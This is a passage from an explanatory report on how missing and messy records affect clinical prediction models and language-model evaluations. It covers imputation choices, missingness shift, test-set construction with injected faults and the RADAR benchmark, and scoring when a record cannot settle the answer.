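In real hospitals, patients and treatments change along with the blanks, which makes the effect of the blanks hard to isolate. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, isolated it using artificial data. He generated 20,000 subjects, each with two characteristics that raised the risk of an outcome. He gave the model the first characteristic when it was recorded, but never the second. About 34% of subjects had the outcome.

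Groenwold then deleted the visible characteristic for about half the subjects and made deletion more likely when both characteristics were low. This imitates a doctor who skips a test because the patient looks well in ways the record doesn't capture. Subjects with a blank had a risk of about 20%, which implies a risk of roughly 48% for the others.

He trained models on these data and applied them to another 20,000 subjects with the same characteristics and risks, changing only which values were missing. One approach filled the blanks with zero and added an indicator that they had been missing. Another used multiple imputation, which draws plausible values for each blank based on the patient's other data. This is usually done several times, but he did it once. For comparison, a model he built and tested on complete data had a c-statistic of 0.663.

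| Blanks when the model is applied | Zero plus indicator: c-statistic | Zero plus indicator: average error in predicted risk | Multiple imputation: c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 points | 0.622 |
| No blanks | 0.663 | +10.4 points | 0.663 |
| A random half of subjects | 0.541 | −2.4 points | 0.663 |
| Everyone | 0.500 | −15.1 points | Not possible |

While the pattern of blanks stays the same, the model with half its data missing does better than the model with complete data, because the blanks contain information about the second characteristic, which the complete data did not include.

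When the blanks become random, the c-statistic falls to 0.541, only a little better than guessing. The c-statistic compares pairs of subjects, one with the outcome and one without. In a quarter of the pairs, both have a recorded value, and the model ranks them correctly 66.3% of the time. In another quarter, both have a blank and get the same prediction, which counts as half right. In the remaining half, one has a value and the other a blank. The model still treats a blank as a sign of low risk, so it ranks nearly every subject with a value above every subject without one, which is now correct only half the time. The total is (0.25 × 0.663) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.541, which matches the simulated result.

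With no blanks, the model ranks subjects as well as the complete-data model does, but its predictions are too high by 10.4 percentage points on average, with a predicted risk of about 45% where the true figure is 34%. It learned the effect of the visible characteristic only from subjects who had been worth testing, and it now applies that effect to everyone. A tester who checked only the c-statistic would miss this error. The ranking is unaffected because the model has a single predictor, so any version in which risk rises with that predictor puts people in the same order. In a model with many predictors, the ranking could get worse too.

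The figure of 0.663 for multiple imputation with random blanks is higher than a model could reach in live use. Groenwold let the software use the outcome when it filled in the missing values, including those of the new subjects, but in live use nobody knows the outcome yet. Half the subjects have no value for the only predictor, so a live model can do no better than give them all the same risk. If it gave them the average risk, it would reach a c-statistic of about 0.60, by the same calculation with pairs. That is still better than the indicator's 0.541, so the indicator does harm here, but the gap is about half as wide as in the table.

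Groenwold stresses that this is one artificial dataset, and that no method came out best in every scenario.

### How a blank changes its meaning

A model can itself cause the change. Suppose family doctors measure cholesterol only in patients who seem to be at risk of heart disease. A model trained on their records learns that a missing measurement means low risk. If the doctors then learn that the model uses cholesterol, they may start measuring it in more patients. The remaining blanks increasingly have other causes, such as a lost sample or a patient who refused the test, but the model still treats them as a sign of low risk. Healthy patients who now have a measurement get predictions based on patients whom doctors had considered at risk. In the simulation, this error made predictions 10 points too high.

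Groenwold calls this feedback loop "the curse of knowing". He expects it to be stronger when doctors can see a model's inputs, as on a printed score chart, than when the model runs inside the record system and only flags high-risk patients. Even then, staff may find out which inputs the model needs. For instance, Danish hospitals now enter two of CLL-TIM's key fields in structured form, so those fields will be blank for different patients than before.

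Record-keeping can also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with an American healthcare provider whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Public health data showed that between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the provider hearing about it. If its patients were typical of the region, between 59% and 84% of those without a vaccination on record had been vaccinated. Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would abruptly change the data even if the patients stayed the same.

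Zhou and colleagues limit the term missingness shift to changes of this kind, in which the patients and their outcomes stay the same. They show that such a shift can make a model much less accurate when the data don't distinguish a blank from a genuine zero or "no". For example, a record might have two fields for the same blood value, one for each of two laboratories. At the hospital where the model was trained, the first field is nearly always blank and the second nearly always filled, so the model relies on the second. At a hospital that uses the other laboratory, the model reads a zero in the second field for almost everyone, and does no better than always predicting the average. In another example, with two related measurements, there is no limit to how many times larger the model's error can be than the error from always predicting the average.

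Indicators would help in the two-laboratory example, because a model could learn to use whichever field is filled. Zhou and colleagues prove that if blanks occur by chance, or depend only on fields that are always filled, the best model that uses indicators remains the best after the shift. A real model would still need enough flexibility and enough training examples of each pattern of blanks to come close to that ideal. The guarantee does not cover the simulation above, where blanks in the training data depended on an unrecorded characteristic. Indicators are therefore riskier when more can be inferred about a patient from which fields are blank.

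Digitale and colleagues found that the amount of missing data affected model performance more than the missingness mechanism did. For each outcome they predicted, they created 300 versions of their intensive-care data, using five mechanisms and three amounts of missing data. Within each version, the training and test records had the same mechanism, so the result doesn't show how well models cope when the pattern of blanks changes.

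### With every field filled, or with the usual gaps?

A test of a predictive model can estimate how well the model would perform if every field were filled, or how well it will perform with the gaps that occur in use. The first estimate matters if staff must complete the form before the software returns a score, and the second matters if the software accepts blanks and fills them itself. Testers usually have incomplete data in both cases, but they should handle the blanks differently in each.

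To estimate performance on complete records, testers need to reconstruct the missing values as well as they can. They may use the outcome for this, since they already know it and are not imitating a live prediction. Multiple imputation needs the outcome, because otherwise the filled-in values are too weakly related to it. Groenwold's 0.663 for multiple imputation with random blanks matches the score on complete data, and should be read as an estimate of performance in a hospital that measures the predictor in every patient.

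To estimate performance on records with gaps, testers should leave the gaps in the test data and fill them exactly as the live software will, without using the outcome. Mi and colleagues point out that ordinary multiple imputation is awkward here even apart from that restriction, because the software would need to keep the original patients' data in secure storage and redo the imputation for each new patient. A fixed formula that predicts the missing value from the other fields is much easier to install.

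In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when testers mix up the two. They simulated 600 scenarios, with 100,000 patients to develop each model and another 100,000 to test it. For a model that requires every field, multiple imputation that included the outcome gave accurate test results in most cases. When the blanks depended on the missing value itself, no method recovered the performance on complete records. Testers would then have to obtain the missing values, at least for a sample of patients.

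For models that accept blanks, only testing with the method of handling blanks planned for live use gave reliably accurate performance estimates. This is partly true by definition, since Tsvetanova and colleagues took the score under that method as the correct one. Other methods, including common ones, gave noticeably different scores, which is the more useful finding. Published studies often test a model with multiple imputation and then recommend filling blanks with the average in practice. The simulations show that this gives a biased estimate of performance.

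QRISK, a widely used model of heart disease risk, has a similar mismatch between development and use. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, its developers filled in missing values using multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a model that will be used on complete records, but the live version replaces missing values with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues think such a model would ideally have two versions, one for complete records and one for incomplete records, each tested separately, but developers rarely do this.

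The error in a test result depended mainly on how the testers filled the blanks, and much less on how the developers had filled them. A hospital that tests a model from elsewhere should therefore fill blanks the way its own software will, even if the developers used another method. It also needs test records with the same pattern of blanks as its live records. Tsvetanova and colleagues assume that the test data represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. If doctors have since changed what they measure, a test on last year's records will be inaccurate even if the hospital fills the blanks as its software will.

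### Telling a language model what nobody measured

A language model not trained on a hospital's records cannot have learned what a blank means there, but it may still have learned from medical texts why doctors order certain tests. *Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) tested whether ten language models could use such knowledge. The models ranged from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to OpenAI's GPT-5, and included MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine.

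The researchers sampled 5,000 patients from the public hospital database MIMIC-IV. Each model received a patient's most recent results as of 48 hours after admission, for up to 29 laboratory tests, and had to give the probability of three outcomes: a stay of more than seven days, death in hospital, and readmission within 30 days. One version of the prompt left out tests without a result, while another listed them as "not measured during observation window". Two more versions added to each of these an instruction to reason about why measurements might be missing and how that could affect the answer.

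The blanks contained useful information. A logistic regression trained on the same patients ranked them better and was better calibrated when it had missing-value indicators. Eight of the ten largest effects in its prediction of death came from indicators, and the other two came from the recorded values of age and urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. The individual effects are hard to interpret, though. A missing red cell count lowered the predicted risk of death, while a missing haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) raised it, even though laboratories usually report both from the same blood sample.

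Language models can produce sensible explanations for blanks. For one 42-year-old patient, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B attributed the missing lactate measurement to doctors not suspecting severe sepsis or shock. It interpreted the missing blood gases as a sign of normal breathing and estimated a 30% chance of a long stay.

But naming the missing tests did not reliably improve predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues looked mainly at calibration. When predicting long stays, GPT-OSS 20B improved with every change, and most of all when given both the "not measured" entries and the instruction. When predicting death in hospital, the same model got worse. Qwen3 14B was about as well calibrated as GPT-OSS 20B when the lists left out missing tests, but its calibration error rose by more than 50% when the researchers asked it to consider them. The team repeated the experiment with records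 from Columbia University's medical centre, which are not public and so could not have been in the models' training data, and again found mixed effects.

Extra information cannot hurt an ideal predictor, which could ignore it. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore split the effect of naming the blanks into two parts: the benefit to an ideal predictor and the change in the model's own errors. A model may misinterpret a missing test or perform worse with a longer prompt, and either problem can outweigh the benefit.

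The scores also leave out some failures, because the researchers compared only patients for whom every model had returned a usable probability. In the readmission task, Llama 3.1 8B gave a badly formatted answer for 189 of the 5,000 MIMIC-IV patients without the instruction and for 764 with it. A hospital would have received no usable prediction for those patients.

Kobayashi and colleagues' statistics don't establish their conclusion that larger models tend to benefit from information about missing tests, while smaller ones can suffer. They estimated how the effects of the "not measured" entries and of the instruction varied with model size, for three outcomes, two performance measures and two hospital datasets. None of the resulting 24 size trends was statistically significant, as they acknowledge. All 12 calibration trends favoured larger models, but these are not independent results,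 because they come largely from the same few models. Only 4 of the 12 AUROC trends favoured larger models, and the strongest of the 12 went the other way, with the instruction helping larger models less than smaller ones at predicting long stays.

The clearer statistical result is that the instruction could do harm. Its estimated effect was significantly negative in 4 of the 12 analyses, three of which concerned death in hospital. The "not measured" entries had no significant effect in any of them. A hospital therefore has to try both formats with the model it plans to use, separately for each outcome, rather than rely on the model's size to decide whether to list missing tests.

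## How is a test set built from missing, noisy and irregular data?

How a model responds to messy records depends on the model, the task and local habits of record-keeping, so an organisation usually needs a test set made from records like its own. Testers can build one in six steps:

1. List the kinds of mess that occur in use, drawing on system logs, incident reports and the staff who enter or read the records.
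2. Measure how common each kind is.
3. Collect real cases of each kind, or create them by perturbing clean records.
4. Write down the correct response to each case before any model sees it.
5. Check every case.
6. Keep a clean twin of each case, which is the same record and question without the mess.

### Listing the faults and counting them

Each source of information misses some faults. Logs record crashes and rejected files, but not cases where a model treated a placeholder as real data and produced a plausible risk score. Incident reports cover mistakes that somebody noticed and thought serious. Staff know about habits that appear in neither, such as entering 1 January 1900 when a patient doesn't know her date of birth. Similarly, for RADAR, a test of how language models analyse faulty tables, Gu and colleagues asked 12 data scientists to draw on their own experience to design contradictions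 that a leading model would get wrong.

A database query can count blanks, known placeholders, exact duplicates and trips with an end time earlier than their start time. For faults a query can't detect, such as a doctor's note that contradicts a coded field, people have to read a random sample of records. If they read 500 records and find 15 with contradictions, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%.

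Error rates vary widely between datasets, so published rates are a poor substitute for counting the errors in the data at hand. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the error rates of 13 datasets, most of them chosen because their errors had occurred naturally. The rates range from 0.01% for a set of sensor readings to 34.21% for a set of company records.

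Testers should count faulty records as well as faulty cells. If each of 20 fields is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of records contain at least one error. If the errors cluster in the same few records, the share is smaller.

### Collecting real cases

Real messy records are the most direct evidence of how a system will perform, but a random sample contains few of the rare kinds. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a system fails on fewer than 1% of records with contradictory fields. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

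p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n

With no failures in 300 cases, p is 0.99%, so the hospital can put the failure rate below about 1%. One failure raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

If 3% of records have contradictory fields, a hospital needs to sample about 10,000 records at random to get 300 such cases on average, and about 11,000 to be 95% sure of getting at least 300.

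Testers can reduce this work by oversampling, which means taking many or all of the records with a rare fault and only a fraction of the ordinary ones. If a query can find the fault, they can collect 300 cases in minutes. Otherwise, somebody still has to read thousands of records, but experts need to write correct answers for only a few hundred.

An oversampled test set contains far more mess than the system will meet in use, so its plain average is misleading. Testers correct this by weighting each slice by its true share, as in this invented example:

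| Kind of record | Share in use | Records in test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 400 | 95% |
| Blank field | 7% | 300 | 80% |
| Contradictory fields | 3% | 300 | 60% |

The model is right on 800 of the 1,000 test records, or 80%. Its expected accuracy in use is (0.90 × 95) + (0.07 × 80) + (0.03 × 60) = 92.9%. The slices must not overlap, so a record with both faults needs a slice of its own or a rule that assigns it to one of the two.

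Oversampling rare slices makes their accuracy estimates much more precise and the overall estimate slightly less precise. In this example, the margin of error for overall accuracy is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample of 1,000. For contradictory records, the margin is 5.5 points, compared with 17.5 for a random sample, which would contain only about 30 of them.

Testers cannot average AUROC across slices this way, but they can weight each record by its slice's share of records in use divided by that slice's share of the test set. A clean record here has a weight of 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25, and a contradictory one has a weight of 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.1. Each pair of patients then counts in proportion to the product of their two weights.

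Weighting cannot correct a sample drawn from incident reports. Those cases were included because something went wrong, so their failure rate cannot be used to estimate the rate among similar records that caused no complaint. They are useful as a separate group for checking that a known failure does not recur.

The calculations also assume that the cases are independent. If all 300 blanks come from the same broken sensor, a system that handles one will probably handle the rest, so the 300 cases provide little more evidence than one would.

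### Removing values from clean records

Testers can create as many cases of a rare fault as they need by altering clean records, and they can use each original record as the clean version for comparison. To simulate missing values, they have to choose a missingness mechanism as well as how many values to remove.

Suppose 1,000 patients all have a lactate result. Half are in intensive care, where 60% of the results are high, and half are on general wards, where 20% are high. Overall, 40% are high. Testers can delete about 200 results in three ways:

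| Mechanism | Chance of deleting a result | High results among those left |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | 20% for everyone | 40% |
| Missing at random | 35% on general wards, 5% in intensive care | 44% |
| Missing not at random | 30% if normal, 5% if high | 48% |

The number of blanks is about the same each time, so differences in a model's performance come from which values are missing. An analyst who knows each patient's unit can correct the 44%, but can't correct the 48% from the remaining data.

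Software can automate these deletions. *MechDetect* (2025) removed values from 101 complete datasets under all three mechanisms, at rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the affected column.

A test set built from complete hospital records may over-represent sicker patients, since complete records often belong to them. If testers delete each field separately, the combinations of blanks may also be unrealistic. They can instead copy the pattern of blanks from a live record onto a complete record of a similar patient, so that fields which usually go missing together still do. The copied pattern doesn't show whether a value was missing because of what it would have been. Testers have to assume how strongly the blanks depend on the missing values, and should try several strengths.

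Deleting a value from a record does not always remove the information. If a table has lost a patient's body mass index but still has the height and weight, a model can calculate it. The value may also appear in a free-text note or a second file. Testers must decide whether to test the model's ability to recover a missing value or to abstain without it. To test abstention, they must remove every other source of the value. They should delete values from the raw record, before the live software fills any blanks, or they will test only part of the system.

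### Varying how bad the mess is

Severity can mean how many values are faulty or how far each one is from the truth. In *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues made versions of 100 rows of American property data with 10%, 30% and 50% injected errors. They used several forms of missing value, including an empty string, "nan", −1 and "Unknown", because a model may recognise some and not others. Each faulty cell had only one type of error. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) changed 10%, 20% or 30% of cells, using typing errors, open and disguised missing values, swapped cells and random numerical noise.

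It helps if the 30% version keeps all the errors of the 10% version and adds new ones. Otherwise, a drop in performance between the two levels might come from a few harmful cells. High error levels can show where a system breaks down, but a result at 50% is of little use to a company with errors in 3% of its cells.

The size of an error affects what a model could reasonably do about it. Changing a 5.3-mile taxi trip to 410 miles tests whether the model notices an impossible value. If testers change it to 6.3 miles, nobody reading the row could tell it was wrong, so a model's failure to notice should not count as a mistake.

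The position of errors in a table can also matter. Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows of 60 tables up or down without changing their contents or the correct answer. Without code tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant faulty rows in 43.9% of trials when they were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Two other models showed the same tendency. When the models could use code, the effect was weaker and within the margin of error. A test that always puts errors in the first few rows could therefore produce lower scores than one that spreads them at random.

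### Writing and checking the correct answers

For each case, testers need to record what a careful analyst would do with the fault. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed 154 of RADAR's faulty tables, they corrected a row if the table contained enough evidence for every correction the row needed, and otherwise excluded the row from the calculation. Cases in which the record doesn't determine the answer need other rules, which the next section covers.

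Two people reviewed each table independently, and one of the researchers checked their work and settled disagreements. The reviewers could use the official answer only to check their final calculation. This matters because someone who knows the answer can work backwards to a "fault" that nobody would otherwise notice.

In 13 of the 154 tables, the reviewers found no faulty row that could affect the answer, although Gu and colleagues had designed every perturbation to make a naive calculation go wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not explain these cases. The fault may be invisible in the table or irrelevant to the question. Either way, the item needs rechecking before it counts against a model.

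Automatic checks can remove some bad items before people see them. For TrustDABench, Shi and colleagues used a program to confirm each edit and a language model that had not seen the editing plan to judge whether the question was still answerable. They then kept only the items accepted by at least 90% of expert votes, which was about 86% of the items they had constructed.

A test set also needs records that the system should leave unchanged, including clean records and unusual but correct values, such as the high salary of the head of security. Without them, a system that deletes everything odd could get a high score. Alibaba's Qwen Plus inspected the 13 tables without a relevant fault, each in five different row orders. Across the five orders, it flagged at least one row as suspect in 10 of the 13 tables.

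### What a clean twin adds

A model may get a messy case wrong because the question is hard, and would have got it wrong on a clean record as well. Testers can separate the two causes by asking the same question about both versions. Suppose a model answers 200 such pairs:

| | Messy version right | Messy version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 145 | 35 |
| Clean version wrong | 5 | 15 |

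The model scores 90% on the clean records and 75% on the messy ones, a drop of 15 points with a margin of error of about 6 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 records, the margin would be about 7 points, and one set might have harder questions. The 15 questions that the model got wrong on both the clean and messy records are not evidence that it struggles with messy data.

In five pairs, the system answered only the messy version correctly. A fault should not help, so these results are probably due to chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and testers can measure this variation by running the clean records twice. If 5 answers out of 200 change from right to wrong between two identical runs, about 5 of the 35 losses may be due to this variation rather than the faults in the records.

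A real messy record has no clean version to compare it with until somebody repairs it, for example by finding the missing value on a paper form. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with 154 faulty tables. GPT-5 Mini, using code tools, answered 47.4% of questions correctly on the faulty tables and 97.4% after reviewers repaired them. The questions were the same, so the model could do nearly all the calculations, and the faults account for the 50-point gap. When the researchers left the faults in place but marked each one, the score was 58.4%, an improvement within the margin of error. This model's larger difficulty was therefore deciding what to do about a fault rather than noticing it.

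A buyer choosing between models needs each model's scores on both the original and the changed test set, not just the size of the drop. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a changed test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses more accuracy but is still slightly more accurate on the changed data.

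### RADAR: a worked example

RADAR, which Google researchers published in 2025, uses programs to carry out most of these steps, so one design can produce many test tables. Data scientists began with cleaned versions of 27 real tables, on subjects from taxi trips to nurses' pay, and wrote 53 questions, each with a single answer that a program could calculate.

For each question, experts wrote functions that take the clean table and return two others. The perturbed table contains a fault that affects the question. The recovered table is the result of handling that fault properly. The model is given only the perturbed table, and a separate function calculates the true answer from the recovered table.

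The answer comes from the recovered table, not the clean one, because the clean table may contain values that an analyst has no way to recover. Suppose four taxi fares are $20, $24, $16 and $30, and the question asks for the average. On the clean table it is $22.50. The perturbation changes the $30 to −1, and a program that treats this as a fare gets $14.75. A careful analyst cannot work out the original fare from the rest of the table, so they drop the trip and get $20. They would be marked wrong if the answer key were based on the clean table. If the other columns could supply the lost value, as with a body mass index, the recovered table would contain it.

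RADAR has five types of fault, which Gu and colleagues call artifacts:

- missing data, meaning empty cells
- bad values, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST"
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" in one column
- inconsistent logic, such as an end time before the start time

The experts wrote 260 perturbation functions, each of which changes at least one row or cell but no more than 10% of the rows. The same function works on tables of different sizes, so the researchers could vary the length and the number of columns while keeping the question and the type of fault the same. This produced 2,980 instances, each combining a question, a table size and either one type of fault or none.

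Gu and colleagues tested nine models on a subset of 313 instances that covers all 53 questions. An answer had to match the key exactly, apart from a small tolerance for rounding. These are the results for four of the models when they could run Python code:

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.1% |
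| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 73.6% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 39.6% | 47.2% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 48.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered every clean question correctly, but only 41.1% of the questions with contradictory fields. A buyer who looked only at scores on clean questions would have preferred it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much better with missing data. The models' instructions described all five types of fault and told them to correct or discard flawed data.

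Code helped more with some repairs than with others. With it, o4-mini was right in 67.6% of cases that required dropping rows, but in only 44.8% of those that required working out the correct value from other cells. Gu and colleagues observed that models with code could apply routine steps, such as deleting every row with a blank, without identifying the problem. Code did make table size much less important. Without it, accuracy fell to almost zero on the largest tables.

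The 2,980 instances are not fully independent, because they all come from the same 53 questions and 27 tables. o4-mini's score of 50.9% with missing data represents 27 correct answers out of 53, with a confidence interval of roughly 38% to 64%. In later work, Zhang and colleagues accounted for this dependence by grouping questions by source table when they calculated margins of error.

These models date from 2025. In August and September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran five others on the same 313 instances. With code tools, their scores ranged from 32.6% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 59.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GPT-5 Mini at 56.9%. These totals include the clean tables. Combining o4-mini's results in the same way gives about 68%, so the newer models did not improve on it. But they are mostly small or inexpensive models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with its reasoning mode off, whereas o4-mini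 ran at high reasoning effort. The scores therefore don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

RADAR's scores don't estimate how often a system would fail in ordinary work. Every perturbed table is meant to have a fault that changes the answer, whereas many faults in real tables don't affect the question being asked. But each RADAR table has only one type of fault, and real ones often have several. Gu and colleagues also left out cases with more than one reasonable correction, because they wanted answers that a program could mark.

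### Are injected errors like real ones?

The main objection to perturbed records is that their errors may differ from those that people and machines make. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with BART, a widely used program that inserts errors by rule. It can change the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and a running time of "142 min" to "142 mix". Such mistakes are rare in practice. A system could learn to catch them and still miss a believable error, such as the title of a different film.

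Their alternative, TableEG, is a language model they trained on errors from 12 real datasets. It replaced the same title with "The Truman Show" and the running time with "521 min". On a measure of similarity to real errors, TableEG averaged 77.8%, compared with 49.4% for BART and 50.5% for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model without this training. This measure favours TableEG because the researchers computed it from TableEG's own internal representation of the text.

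It is more useful to check whether error-detection software performs equally well on generated and real errors. Liu and colleagues tested three detection programs on four datasets. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct (1 is perfect).

| Dataset | Raha: generated / real | Holistic: generated / real | Horizon: generated / real |
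|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Movies | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Company | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Marketing | 0.59 / 0.36 | No result | 0.06 / 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores align closely in nearly all cases. The marketing data are a clear exception, since Raha did much better on the generated errors than on the real ones. An average can also hide differences, as in the company data, where Horizon found 83% of the generated errors but only 36% of the real ones.

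However, the programs rank in the same order on generated and real errors in all four datasets. A tester using the generated errors would have picked the best program, but could have badly misjudged how many errors it would miss. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the programs differ so much that even crude errors might have ranked them correctly. TableEG was also trained on errors from these four datasets, an advantage it would not have at an organisation with no labelled errors of its own.

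### Evidence from images

Researchers have studied the question more thoroughly for images, where they can compare artificial blur or fog with photographs taken in bad conditions. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Models that performed unusually well on artificial changes often had little or no advantage on natural ones, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped with natural changes, but it did not always work.

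*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of artificial changes predict robustness to natural ones much better than others. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared models that label every part of a street scene. The models' scores on artificially altered images and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain and snow had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would be perfect.

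For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.349 between artificial and real fog. Artificial brightness changes correlated only weakly with real night scenes (0.270). Artificial frost (0.680) predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. So an artificial fault named after a real one may not be the best substitute for it.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable substitute overall. This seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Taori and colleagues asked whether a model did better than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. Agnihotri and colleagues compared the scores themselves. A generally better model will tend to score higher on both kinds of image, which may explain part of the correlation they found. Both results could be true,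 because artificial faults can help identify the better model without showing whether a particular technique has made it more robust.

### How testers can answer the objection

An artificial blank imitates a real one more closely than artificial fog in an image imitates real fog, because an empty cell looks the same whether a tester or a nurse left it empty. The choice of cells can still be unrealistic, but testers can base it on which cells are empty in live records. Typing errors and contradictions are harder to imitate, because their content matters as well as their position.

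Some databases keep a history of corrections, with each wrong entry and the value that replaced it. These are real errors with known answers, and testers can insert them into other records. The history includes only mistakes that somebody caught, which may be easier to spot than the rest. Tools that generate errors are also starting to make them more realistic. *CURED* (2026), for example, is a demonstration program that generates errors from models of how they arise in practice.

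Testers can also check whether injected faults are realistic by including real and injected cases of the same fault in one test. Suppose a model handles 62% of 100 real contradictions and 65% of 1,000 injected ones. The margin of error for the real cases is nearly 10 points, so the test could miss a moderate difference, but the injected cases are not wildly misleading. If the model handled 90% of the injected cases instead, the testers would know that those cases were too easy. They could still use them to find out which change causes a failure, but should estimate the failure rate from the real cases.

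### When nobody has a clean version

Real messy data often have no trusted clean version to compare with. An odd value may be an error, a rare but correct reading or an undocumented local convention. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) tested seven data-cleaning systems on three datasets, covering credit, patient records and radiation monitoring. Each dataset was used in its original state and with about 30 injected errors. The paper scored the systems on the injected errors. For the original data, it reported only what the systems did, such as how many problems they flagged, because nobody could say which flags were right.

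He also planted five unusual but valid values in each altered dataset to see whether the systems would wrongly change them. A simple program that used fixed checks and no language model was best at finding the injected errors, with an F1 score of 0.561. The best of the six systems built on GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.421.

Injecting errors into data that may already contain some makes a system's flags harder to score. Fadlallah counted a flag as correct only if it matched an injected error, so flagging a genuine error in the original data would have counted as a false alarm. Testers can reduce this problem by running each system on the data before and after the injection and checking which flags are new. This shows whether the system reacted to the injected fault, but not whether the earlier flags were right.

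Fadlallah's measure of how well the planted valid values survived covers only those that a system had flagged as possible problems. Five systems scored zero, but they may have left every valid value unchanged because they never flagged any. Counting how many planted values were unchanged at the end would have avoided this ambiguity.

Having experts clean the source tables first, as was done for RADAR, gives a more reliable answer key, but it takes time and removes real errors that might have made good test cases. It takes less work to find the correct values for a random sample of the messy records by checking paper forms, calling the customer or repeating the measurement. A few hundred records may be enough to estimate the error rate and to see whether injected errors resemble the real ones. Some values can no longer be checked, such as the blood pressure of a patient who has since gone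 home, so testers need a scoring method for them that does not require the true value.

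## How should a system be scored when the record does not settle the question?

Testers can often score an answer without knowing the missing value by checking whether that value could change the correct answer. If it could not, the system should answer despite the gap. Abstaining whenever data are missing is therefore wrong in many cases, and a test that rewards every refusal on an incomplete record favours systems that refuse too much.

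A question is determinable if its answer is the same whatever the missing values turn out to be. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test of language models built around this idea. It uses clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's symptoms and history and compare the total with a threshold.

### Three patients with gaps in their records

The CHADS2 score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

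To find out whether a gap matters, testers work out the total twice. They first assume that every missing item adds as little as possible, which gives the lowest possible score, S_min. Then they assume that every missing item adds as much as possible, which gives the highest, S_max. With a threshold T, there are three outcomes:

- S_min ≥ T: the patient meets the criterion
- S_max < T: the patient does not meet it
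- S_min < T ≤ S_max: the record does not settle the question

Here are three invented patients, all aged 65:

| Patient | Known | Unknown | Possible score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Earlier stroke | Heart failure, blood pressure history, diabetes | 2 to 5 | Yes |
| Ben | No stroke, high blood pressure or diabetes | Heart failure | 0 or 1 | No |
| Clara | High blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes | Earlier stroke | 1 or 3 | Cannot be determined |

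Anna's record lacks three facts and still settles the question, while Clara's lacks only one and does not. A rule that rejects records with too many blanks would get both wrong. Whether a record is complete enough also depends on the question. Anna is at high risk whatever the missing facts are, but nobody could work out her exact score without them.

The same check works outside medicine. In the taxi table at the start, trip A3 has no known fare, and the other four fares add up to $80. The average fare for the five trips was above $15, since it would be $16 even if A3 was free. Whether it was above $20 depends on whether A3 cost more than $20, which the table doesn't show. An analyst could say that the average was below $30 only by assuming that A3 cost less than $70. Testers therefore need to set the plausible range of each field before they label the cases.

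Adding up the extremes works because each item in a score counts separately. If the missing items interact, testers have to try every combination of values, and three yes-or-no blanks have eight combinations.

### What language models do with such cases

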